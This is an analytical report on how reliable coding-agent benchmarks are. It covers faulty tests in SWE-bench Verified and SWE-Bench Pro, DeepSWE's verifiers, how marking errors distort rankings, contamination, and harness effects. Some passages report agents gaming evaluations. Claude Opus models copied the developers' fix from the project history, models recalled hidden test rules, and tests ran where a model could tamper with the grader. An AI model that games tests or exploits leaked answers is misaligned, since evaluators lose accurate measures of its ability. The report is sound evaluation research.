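False passes, by contrast, occur when tests check too little. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found incorrect solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the 49 tasks examined from SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked set of 500, though this doesn't show how often models' incorrect solutions pass in practice. Rajan also found that, across 134 sets of results, leading models scored about 14 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak tests than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. False passes probably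 explain some of the difference, though tasks with weak tests may also be easier in ways the ratings missed.

*SWE-ABS* (2026), which presents a method for making benchmark tests stricter, examined 100 solutions that had passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. In 46%, the logic was wrong, so the code worked in the tested cases but failed in others. Another 29% were incomplete because the model had fixed the main case but missed related parts of the program. The rest confused data types or failed at the limits of a range.

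### The hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of those 500 were still faulty.

The new audit covered 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

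| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require unstated details of the code | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that reject correct solutions are more likely to be among those a strong model keeps failing. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If no correct solution to them could pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, leaving little room for a better model to improve on the best published score at the time, 80.9%. In practice the limit was less strict, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from details memorized in training.

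The audit left out the tasks that o3 always passed, so it could find few false passes. It also didn't check for faulty tasks that o3 had passed and other companies' models had failed, so a benchmark corrected using this audit alone might favour o3 and models like it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it was criticising a benchmark it had made itself, and the two examples above are easy to check against the public code.

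### Added requirements in SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that aims to be harder and to mark fewer correct solutions wrong. The researchers worked for Scale AI, which also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 are public, 858 are private, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The researchers left out trivial edits, and the human solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

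To build a task, they took two consecutive versions of a program, where the second fixed a bug or added a feature. They separated the changes to the tests from the other changes, which became the reference solution. People then rewrote the developers' notes as a clear problem statement and added a list of requirements. If the tests expected particular names for functions or classes, the task was supposed to state them, which should have prevented failures like the one in Pylint. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

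OpenAI's July audit found that these precautions had often failed. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each one. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro.

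Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, which could also contain faults. The engineers had to form their own opinion of each task before using the filter's analysis, but they knew that every task they saw was suspected of being faulty, which might have made them stricter.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public set had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even if that model passed every task that the engineers didn't mark as broken, it must also have passed at least 105 that they did. Weak tests partly explain this. The engineers picked them as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Models may also correctly guess or remember a name that the task doesn't state.

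Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its findings on 9 July, just after xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Critics of the timing accused OpenAI of trusting the test only while it was winning. OpenAI may well have had less reason to defend a benchmark on which its model was doing badly, but we can't infer from its motive whether the tasks are broken.

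Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that OpenAI published its conclusions without saying which tasks it had marked as broken. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the labels or recalculate the ranking with the faulty tasks removed. Ganhotra wants every ranking to come with a record of its audits, a list of any hidden requirements in its tests, and a separate score for the cleaner tasks.

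OpenAI's preferred remedy is for experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. But if a company keeps those tasks private, nobody else can check the marking. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, as an example. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it, but didn't describe the tasks or how it had vetted them.

### Datacurve's comparison with DeepSWE

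Datacurve, a start-up that sells coding data, had criticised SWE-Bench Pro's marking about six weeks before OpenAI did. In late May 2026, it released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, with 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from past changes, and wrote each verifier by hand to check what the program does, whatever names or structure the model chose. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, against about 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, while its instructions are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's.

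Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for 900 trials per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each solution worked, and Datacurve compared those judgements with the verifier's.

| Benchmark | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

If VentureBeat's overall error rate for SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers is correct, its figures for correct solutions rejected (24%) and wrong solutions accepted (8.5%) must be shares of all trials. VentureBeat writes that the verifiers rejected correct solutions 24% of the time, which would mean 24% of the correct solutions. But if the figures were shares of correct and wrong solutions respectively, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. VentureBeat reports that about 32% of all verdicts were wrong, which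 is roughly the sum of the two figures.

The marking looks considerably worse when its errors are measured as shares of the right and wrong solutions. If 50 of every 100 SWE-Bench Pro trials passed, 41.5 of those were right and 8.5 were wrong. Another 24 right solutions failed, so the verifiers would have rejected 24 of the 65.5 right solutions (37%) and accepted 8.5 of the 34.5 wrong ones (25%).

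The estimates are also less precise than 900 trials would suggest. A test that requires an unstated function name can reject correct solutions from all ten configurations, so errors cluster by task. With only 30 tasks, the margin of error on the 24% could be as large as 15 percentage points.

The judge was a language model, so some of the apparent verifier errors may have been its own. It almost always agreed with DeepSWE's verifiers, so it was probably not making mistakes at random. But Datacurve designed both the comparison and the benchmark that came out best, and it profits if customers think its data is better than its competitors'. The company did publish its tasks and the full record of the models' attempts, so others can look for errors.

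OpenAI's later audit supports the general finding that SWE-Bench Pro has serious marking problems. The two headline figures, 32% and 30%, are close partly by coincidence, because Datacurve counted wrong verdicts and OpenAI counted faulty tasks.

### Corrections to DeepSWE

DeepSWE also had faults. Five days after its release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, checked whether each reference solution passed its own verifier. At first all 113 failed because Kim's computer lacked some software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when rerun individually. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable, or other software they depended on had changed.

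Four tasks are only 3.5% of DeepSWE, so this is a much smaller problem than the one in SWE-Bench Pro. Still, Datacurve's very low error rates for DeepSWE should not be taken as exact, because they came from 30 tasks, and a random sample of 30 would miss all four of Kim's tasks more than a quarter of the time. Kim also confirmed that one DeepSWE task was original, and asked Datacurve to publish the same check for the rest.

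In mid-June, Datacurve released a corrected version, described in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). The company removed unreliable tests and repaired tasks affected by changes in other software, possibly including some of Kim's four. It also began grading each solution in a fresh container. Previously, the tests ran in the same place where the model had been working, so the model could in principle have tampered with the testing software.

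Datacurve ran ten configurations on both versions, and their scores changed by between −3.8 and +9.1 percentage points. The order at the top stayed the same. Further down, Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. Gemini's gain is larger than the published margins of error, but the new marking may not be the only cause, because Datacurve changed several things at once.

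DeepSWE's marking is better, but its tasks don't represent all programming. None are in C++ or Java, few involve finding a bug or reorganising existing code, and none come from private company software.

### How wrong marks change a ranking

The effect of marking errors on scores follows from a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks that a model really solves, a the share of wrong solutions that pass, and b the share of right solutions that fail. The model's score is then:

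score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

The first part counts right solutions that pass, and the second adds wrong ones that slip through. For two models that face the same a and b, the extra a cancels out when we subtract one score from the other:

gap in scores = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − b)

If, hypothetically, 10% of wrong solutions pass and 20% of right ones fail, this gives a factor of 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

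| Tasks really solved | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 0% | 10% |

If a benchmark rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a perfect model scores 80% and one that solves nothing scores 10%. A model that solves 80% of the tasks then leads one that solves 50% by 21 points instead of 30.

The two models are still in the right order, but smaller gaps are harder to tell from chance. A true lead of five points shrinks to 3.5, while the random error from testing on a few hundred tasks stays about the same. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI's own ranking, has margins of about 3.6 points around most of its leading scores, so a 3.5-point lead would be easy to miss.

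With the 25% and 37% rates from the earlier Datacurve calculation, the factor is about 0.39. At a factor of zero, every model would get the same score. If we had treated Datacurve's percentages as separate rates for right and wrong solutions, we would have got 0.675 and greatly underestimated the compression.

Marking errors can reverse the order of two models when the tests accept a different share of each model's wrong solutions or reject a different share of its right ones. Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks and model B solves 60%, and the tests pass 10% of each model's wrong solutions. Model B's code is more like the original developers', so the tests reject only 10% of its right solutions, compared with 30% of model A's. Model A then scores 52% and model B scores 58%.

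A: 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 52%

B: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58%

Model B now leads by six points, although it is actually ten points worse. VentureBeat describes a real SWE-Bench Pro task with this problem. The developers had moved some code into a separate internal function, and the tests tried to import that function. The tests failed an agent that wrote the same logic directly where the program needed it, although its solution worked.

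Some models also pass more often than others by copying the developers' fix. SWE-Bench Pro's containers included the project's full history, where a model could find that fix. Datacurve reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied it in more than 12% of their reviewed trials, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Copying accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The verifier is right to accept the copied code because it is correct, but the passes distort the ranking in the same way as false passes given only to some models. The models might have solved some of these tasks anyway, so subtracting every copied answer could underestimate their ability.

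The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also found agents looking up existing fixes, a problem that is easier to correct than a bad test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS hid the project history and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the original code. SWE-Bench Pro scores from setups with and without these protections aren't strictly comparable.

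Faults can also be concentrated in hard tasks, where they shrink a strong model's lead. For example, a benchmark might have 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. A weak model solves only the easy ones, and a strong model also solves 20 of the hard ones. If the tests wrongly reject half of those 20 solutions, the strong model's lead falls from 20 points to 10. The tests have rejected only 11% of its correct solutions, but all of them were for tasks the weak model couldn't solve. The repairs to Terminal-Bench helped stronger agents more for much the same reason.

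### The spread between open-weight and closed models

The gaps between models look very different on the two benchmarks. In June 2026, Z.ai published scores on both for the same eight models in *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the description that accompanies the weights of GLM-5.2.

| Model | Type | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 69.2% | 58% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 62.1% | 46.2% |
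| Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | 60.6% | 18% |
| MiniMax M3 | Open-weight | 59% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 58.6% | 70% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 58.4% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 55.4% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 54.2% | 10% |

All eight models fall within 15 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro but are spread over 62 points on DeepSWE. The best closed model leads the best open-weight one by seven points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 24 on DeepSWE. On average, the four closed models lead the open-weight ones by two points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 16 on DeepSWE. But two of the closed models, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better on DeepSWE than most of the open-weight models.

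Marking errors that affect all models equally can't explain this table. They would bring the scores closer together without changing the order, but GPT-5.5 is fifth on one test and first on the other. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 are almost level on SWE-Bench Pro and 52 points apart on DeepSWE. Even the severe factor of 0.39 would only reduce DeepSWE's 62-point spread to about 24 points, which is still wider than the 15-point spread on SWE-Bench Pro.

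The tasks are probably a large part of the reason. DeepSWE's tasks are longer, and a model that reliably makes small changes may fail at a large one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. The setups also differed. Z.ai ran its own model on SWE-Bench Pro with specially written instructions. On the same benchmark, CAIS got 50.5% to 54.7% for GPT-5.4 with different harnesses, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. Differences of a few points in the SWE-Bench Pro column therefore mean little.

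The gap on DeepSWE also narrowed quickly as new models came out. *DeepSWE* gives the first results, from May, in which the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 24%, 46 points behind GPT-5.5. By 20 June, GLM-5.2 had reached 44% on the corrected version, 26 points behind Claude Fable 5, according to a later copy of the *DeepSWE* leaderboard (2026). In September, Kimi K3 scored 68.5% in Datacurve's own runs, less than six points behind GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%, according to the results republished in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

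Datacurve published the tasks and reference solutions in May, so models trained after that could have seen them. The first scores for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that SWE-Bench Pro failed to show a real difference between those two models.

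## Could the models have learned the test tasks in advance?

Some models have learned public test tasks in advance, and there is evidence of this for both closed and open-weight models. In February 2026, OpenAI got closed models from three companies to reproduce fixes or task details from SWE-bench Verified. On newer tasks, the scores of leading open-weight models have not consistently dropped more than those of closed models. But a few recent open-weight models show unusually clear signs of having seen particular tests.

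### Leaked answers and practice tasks

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or solutions. Many developers train their models on the same public projects that SWE-bench's tasks come from. A model that has memorised a fix can pass without working out what is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the screening behind SWE-bench Verified could not control what happened to the tasks after publication.

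A developer can also train a model on many new tasks that resemble those in a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for contamination. Practice on similar tasks can teach a skill that is useful elsewhere, whereas a memorised answer helps with only one task. Models have also sometimes found a published answer while taking a test, which is a fault in the test's setup rather than a result of training.

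### Details that the prompt leaves out

A model has probably seen a task before if it states details that are missing from its prompt and hard to guess. OpenAI automated this check for SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away.

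GPT-5.2 saw a fragment of a bug report and produced the exact fix for a login function in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a bug report and its fix from the task's ID number alone. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model recalled such details, so the probe can't show which company's models had seen the most. The probe included no open-weight models.

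Exposure during training can help a model pass an unfair test. In another Django task, the tests require the edit_only parameter, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Recent scores suggest that many models now have this kind of help. On 1 September 2026, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's audit marked as seriously faulty. The open-weight GLM 5.3 solved 95.4%, so it must have passed at least 59 of those faulty tasks. OpenAI may have judged some tasks too harshly, and strong models may be good at guessing a project's conventions, but exposure probably explains part of both scores.

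In an earlier experiment, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, 2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and a bug report, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its accuracy was 59% on a set of mostly newer tasks from the same projects and a little over half on tasks from other popular projects. The pattern remained when the researchers left out reports that mentioned file paths or imported code.

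An experienced Django developer could often name the right file too, and knowing a project's layout isn't cheating. Comparing older and newer tasks is more informative because they come from the same projects. But the tasks in SWE-bench Verified also have clearer descriptions, because reviewers removed tasks with vague ones. o3 scored 69% on older tasks that weren't screened this way, so clearer descriptions may account for some of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified.

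Liang and colleagues also showed models the code just before each fix and asked them to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for o3-mini. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because many of the fixes are only a line or two long.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar recall in closed and open-weight models. Human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified bug report piece by piece and checked the models' replies for information the experts had not yet given. Every model evaluated showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of tasks and recalled details of the fix or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where a model named only an affected file or function, which is weaker evidence.

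### Hidden rules and leaked exams

There is more specific evidence of exposure to test tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested both models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the terminal benchmark. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, but the instructions don't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

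While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning and asked for its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 on six. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be lucky guesses. For example, a model that knows music theory could guess standard vocal ranges.

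*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites a result that guessing is less likely to explain, from an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed that rule. This suggests that the model's training included the tests or material derived from them, though it doesn't show whether Moonshot included them deliberately.

The same study also found that some base models had memorized whole exams. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave four open base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and its reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capital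 letters.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It copied the typo "examble" from one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. These adjusted scores are probably too low, because a model may have been able to solve some leaked questions without having seen them. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, which is not a believable estimate of its programming ability. But the difference between ERNIE and DeepSeek shows that open-weight developers vary greatly in how well they keep test questions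 out of training.

Outsiders could run this check because the developers had published their base models. They can't run it on a closed model unless its developer offers access to the base version. Liang and colleagues also note that some methods need a model's internal probabilities, which aren't available for commercial models. Open-weight models may therefore have more known leaks partly because they are easier to inspect.

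Developers of closed models can check them for memorised test answers. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 6*, a summary of part of the company's report on the model. The model's gains on SWE-bench remained after Anthropic removed answers that appeared memorised, however strict the filter. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination.

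### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Another way to detect exposure is to change a task's wording or appearance without changing the problem. Chen and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified in four ways. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote relevant passages without changing what they did. They checked that the bug was still there and other features still worked.

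The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved before and after all four changes.

| Model | Type | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |

The open-weight model had the smallest drop, but it needed more than twice as many steps on the altered tasks, and one model can't represent all open-weight models. Gemini's larger drop isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure.

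Rewording the bug report alone did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points. Renaming alone lowered the three models' scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points. Familiar names therefore seem to help models find the right part of a project, even when they haven't memorized the exact wording of the report.

The new names may also have made the code harder to understand. For example, the researchers' method could rename Django's QuerySet, which represents a set of database queries, to LedgerSuite, which would mislead a newcomer too. To test for this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both before and after the changes, which suggests that the changes didn't make the tasks much harder. But if its score had fallen by the same fraction as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved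 only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

MaxxBench changes what a task requires as well as how it looks. It contains 89 modified tasks from DeepSWE, Datacurve's coding benchmark, with tests changed to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

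These drops are consistent with training that focused too closely on DeepSWE, but the modified tasks may also be harder. The researchers didn't rerun any closed models, so their results don't show whether open-weight models lose more than closed ones. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators never added their solutions to the original projects, which limits contamination, but that protection weakened once Datacurve published the solutions itself.

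### Scores on fresh tasks

A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when its training data ended, so researchers compare scores on tasks from before and after this cut-off. An early example is LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests and practice sites. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes how GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did worse on problems published after their cut-offs.

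Such tests need a constant supply of new tasks. LiveCodeBench Pro, a successor, last released a public set for July to September 2025, so most 2026 models may have seen its tasks in training. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench still add tasks from real software projects.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that collects recent bug reports and fixes, and runs every model in the same simple harness. The ranking marks a model's results as possibly contaminated when some tasks are older than the model's release. The February 2026 ranking used 57 tasks from 46 repositories (SWE-rebench, 2026). The table compares eight models' results with their Vals AI scores on the much older SWE-bench Verified.

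| Model | Type | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 78.2% | 65.3% | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 75.8% | 64.4% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 78.8% | 62.3% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 75.0% | 52.5% | 22.5 |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 71.4% | 62.8% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 67.6% | 60.9% | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 70.0% | 58.5% | 11.5 |
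| MiniMax M2.5 | Open-weight | 74.2% | 54.6% | 19.6 |

The open-weight models in this table dropped less on average than the closed ones. This also holds across all 19 models named in both sources, where the nine closed models lost an average of 15.6 points and the ten open-weight models lost 11.0. Part of that difference comes from weak open-weight models whose scores started low and had less room to fall, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which scored about 33% on both tests.

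The drops don't measure contamination directly, because the new tasks may be harder. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing tests, looked at 25 tasks that models failed when they hadn't seen the fix. None of the bug reports suggested a solution, and 15 of the fixes involved several files. A newer set with more tasks like these would lower every model's score. Comparing the drops for different models partly avoids this problem, but the two sources also used different harnesses and sometimes different reasoning settings.

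The result changes slightly if the older scores come from the SWE-bench team's own February 2026 comparison, which Willison reproduced. With those scores, four closed models dropped by an average of about 14 points and three open-weight models by about 15.

The gap between the models also varies by month. AI-Radar (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 SWE-rebench tasks from January, and GLM-5 solved 42.1%. That gap of 9.6 points is wider than the 6.8 points between them on SWE-bench Verified, while the gap in February was only 2.5 points. From the January results alone, GLM-5 would have seemed to depend more on familiar tasks.

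Between the two months, SWE-rebench removed its limit of 80 steps per task and, for some tasks, began giving models the names of functions that the tests use. Either change could have helped GLM-5 more than Claude Opus 4.6. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since one task in February counted for almost two percentage points.

Taken together, these figures don't show that open-weight models drop more than closed ones. They also come from models older than Kimi K3, so they can't show whether the newest open-weight models depend more on familiar tasks.

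### Practising for a benchmark

Open-weight models are suspected of training on similar tasks as well as memorising the tests themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can easily raise public scores by building training environments in which a model attempts tasks that closely resemble the tests and an automatic grader rewards its successes. The argument applies to closed developers too, and the article gives no examples of a particular company building such environments.

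Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3's brittleness "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, and was describing an impression rather than a test result. The hidden-rule experiment only weakly supports this suspicion, because Kimi K3 stated an apparent rule on just one task while working normally. The evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro is much stronger.

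Kimi K3's results on less familiar tests are mixed. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) described its performance on Snorkel's Senior SWE-bench as "last-gen", although the model was close to the leaders on several older benchmarks. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), which makes a popular toolkit for building websites, reported that Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 each succeeded 57 times out of 63 on the project's own coding test, one fewer than Claude Opus 5. Moonshot is unlikely to have tuned a model for such a small test, so this result suggests that Kimi K3 has real skill at this kind of work.

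Training on practice tasks can also teach a model skills that carry over to other tasks. SWE-rebench provides more than 21,000 tasks that developers can use for training, collected in much the same way as the tasks in its ranking. A model that learns from them to search a repository, reproduce a bug and check its own fix should be better at repairing other software. If it learns only how to pass a particular grader, its score will rise but it won't become much more useful.

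Most developers don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can rarely see how closely a company's practice tasks resembled a benchmark. They can still use private tests, including those run by the US government, and altered tasks to measure how much of a model's performance carries over to tasks it hasn't practised. On MaxxBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each kept about four-fifths of their original score. Familiarity may have raised their DeepSWE results considerably, but they could still solve most of the tasks after the requirements changed.

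## How much do the harness, the host and the token budget change an agent's score?

Changing the harness usually moves a model's score by a few percentage points, about as much as running the same test again. Some combinations of model and harness differ by 10 points or more, enough to reorder closely ranked models. Cost varies far more, and in one study the same model cost five times as much in one harness as in another. The host matters mainly for open-weight models, because a badly configured host can lower their scores. Tight limits on tokens or time lower the scores of models that write a lot or work slowly.

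### One run, step by step

Each Terminal-Bench task, such as building the program CompCert from source, comes with a reference solution that shows one way to do it, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Before the run, the evaluator has to choose a harness, a host, a reasoning setting and limits on the attempt.

The harness first sends the model a system prompt, descriptions of its tools and the task instruction. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* explains that Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own harness, passes the model's keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout. Other harnesses supply separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens before the task itself, OpenCode sends 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent,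 which gives the model only a command line, sends 800.

A language model retains nothing between steps, so the harness must resend the earlier conversation with each command's output. A long build can produce thousands of lines, and the conversation may exceed the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode then shorten the history, whereas mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt. In one of Liu and Han's runs, mini-SWE-agent ended 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts for this reason, though the model also failed most of those tasks with the other two harnesses.

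When the context window is small, the way a harness shortens the conversation history can greatly change an agent's score. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a window of 20,480 tokens. It solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness supplied the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. That window is very small by current standards, so the effect should be weaker in most evaluations.

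An attempt can also break for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a host that stops responding. The evaluator can retry it, exclude it or count it as a failure. Liu and Han excluded such attempts.

A run ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, tokens, money or time. The verifier then runs its tests, but the evaluator must decide whether to grade runs that hit a limit. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found that 22 of 81 attempts stopped by the time limit had already produced code that passed, so counting all 81 as failures would have understated what the agents could do.

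### The same model in different harnesses

In September 2026, researchers from UC Berkeley and Arena published HarnessTax, a study of how the same model performs in different harnesses. They ran seven models, including Kimi K3, in each of three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and the open-source Pi. According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), each of the 21 combinations attempted the same 60 tasks three times. Half the tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and half from SWE-bench Lite, a set of fairly self-contained bug fixes. The researchers allowed up to 100 turns per attempt and calculated all costs from one price list.

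The harness barely affected success rates but had a large effect on cost. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of the time in all three harnesses but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi. This was partly because Claude Code's first request to the model contained ten times as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.54 per solved task in Claude Code and $0.44 in Pi.

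Those last figures come from *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026), which also reports a statistical test of the study's 42 comparisons between harnesses. Only one difference in success was statistically significant, fewer than the two or so expected by chance alone. But with 90 attempts per combination on each benchmark, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. It could easily have missed a five-point difference, which would be enough to reorder many leading models.

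Liu and Han used a better baseline, comparing the effect of changing the harness with that of repeating a run. They ran seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Repeating a run typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the harness also changed the result on 13%, and changing the model did so on 26%.

The table shows the share of the 45 tasks that each model solved, averaged over repeated runs where there were any.

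| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |
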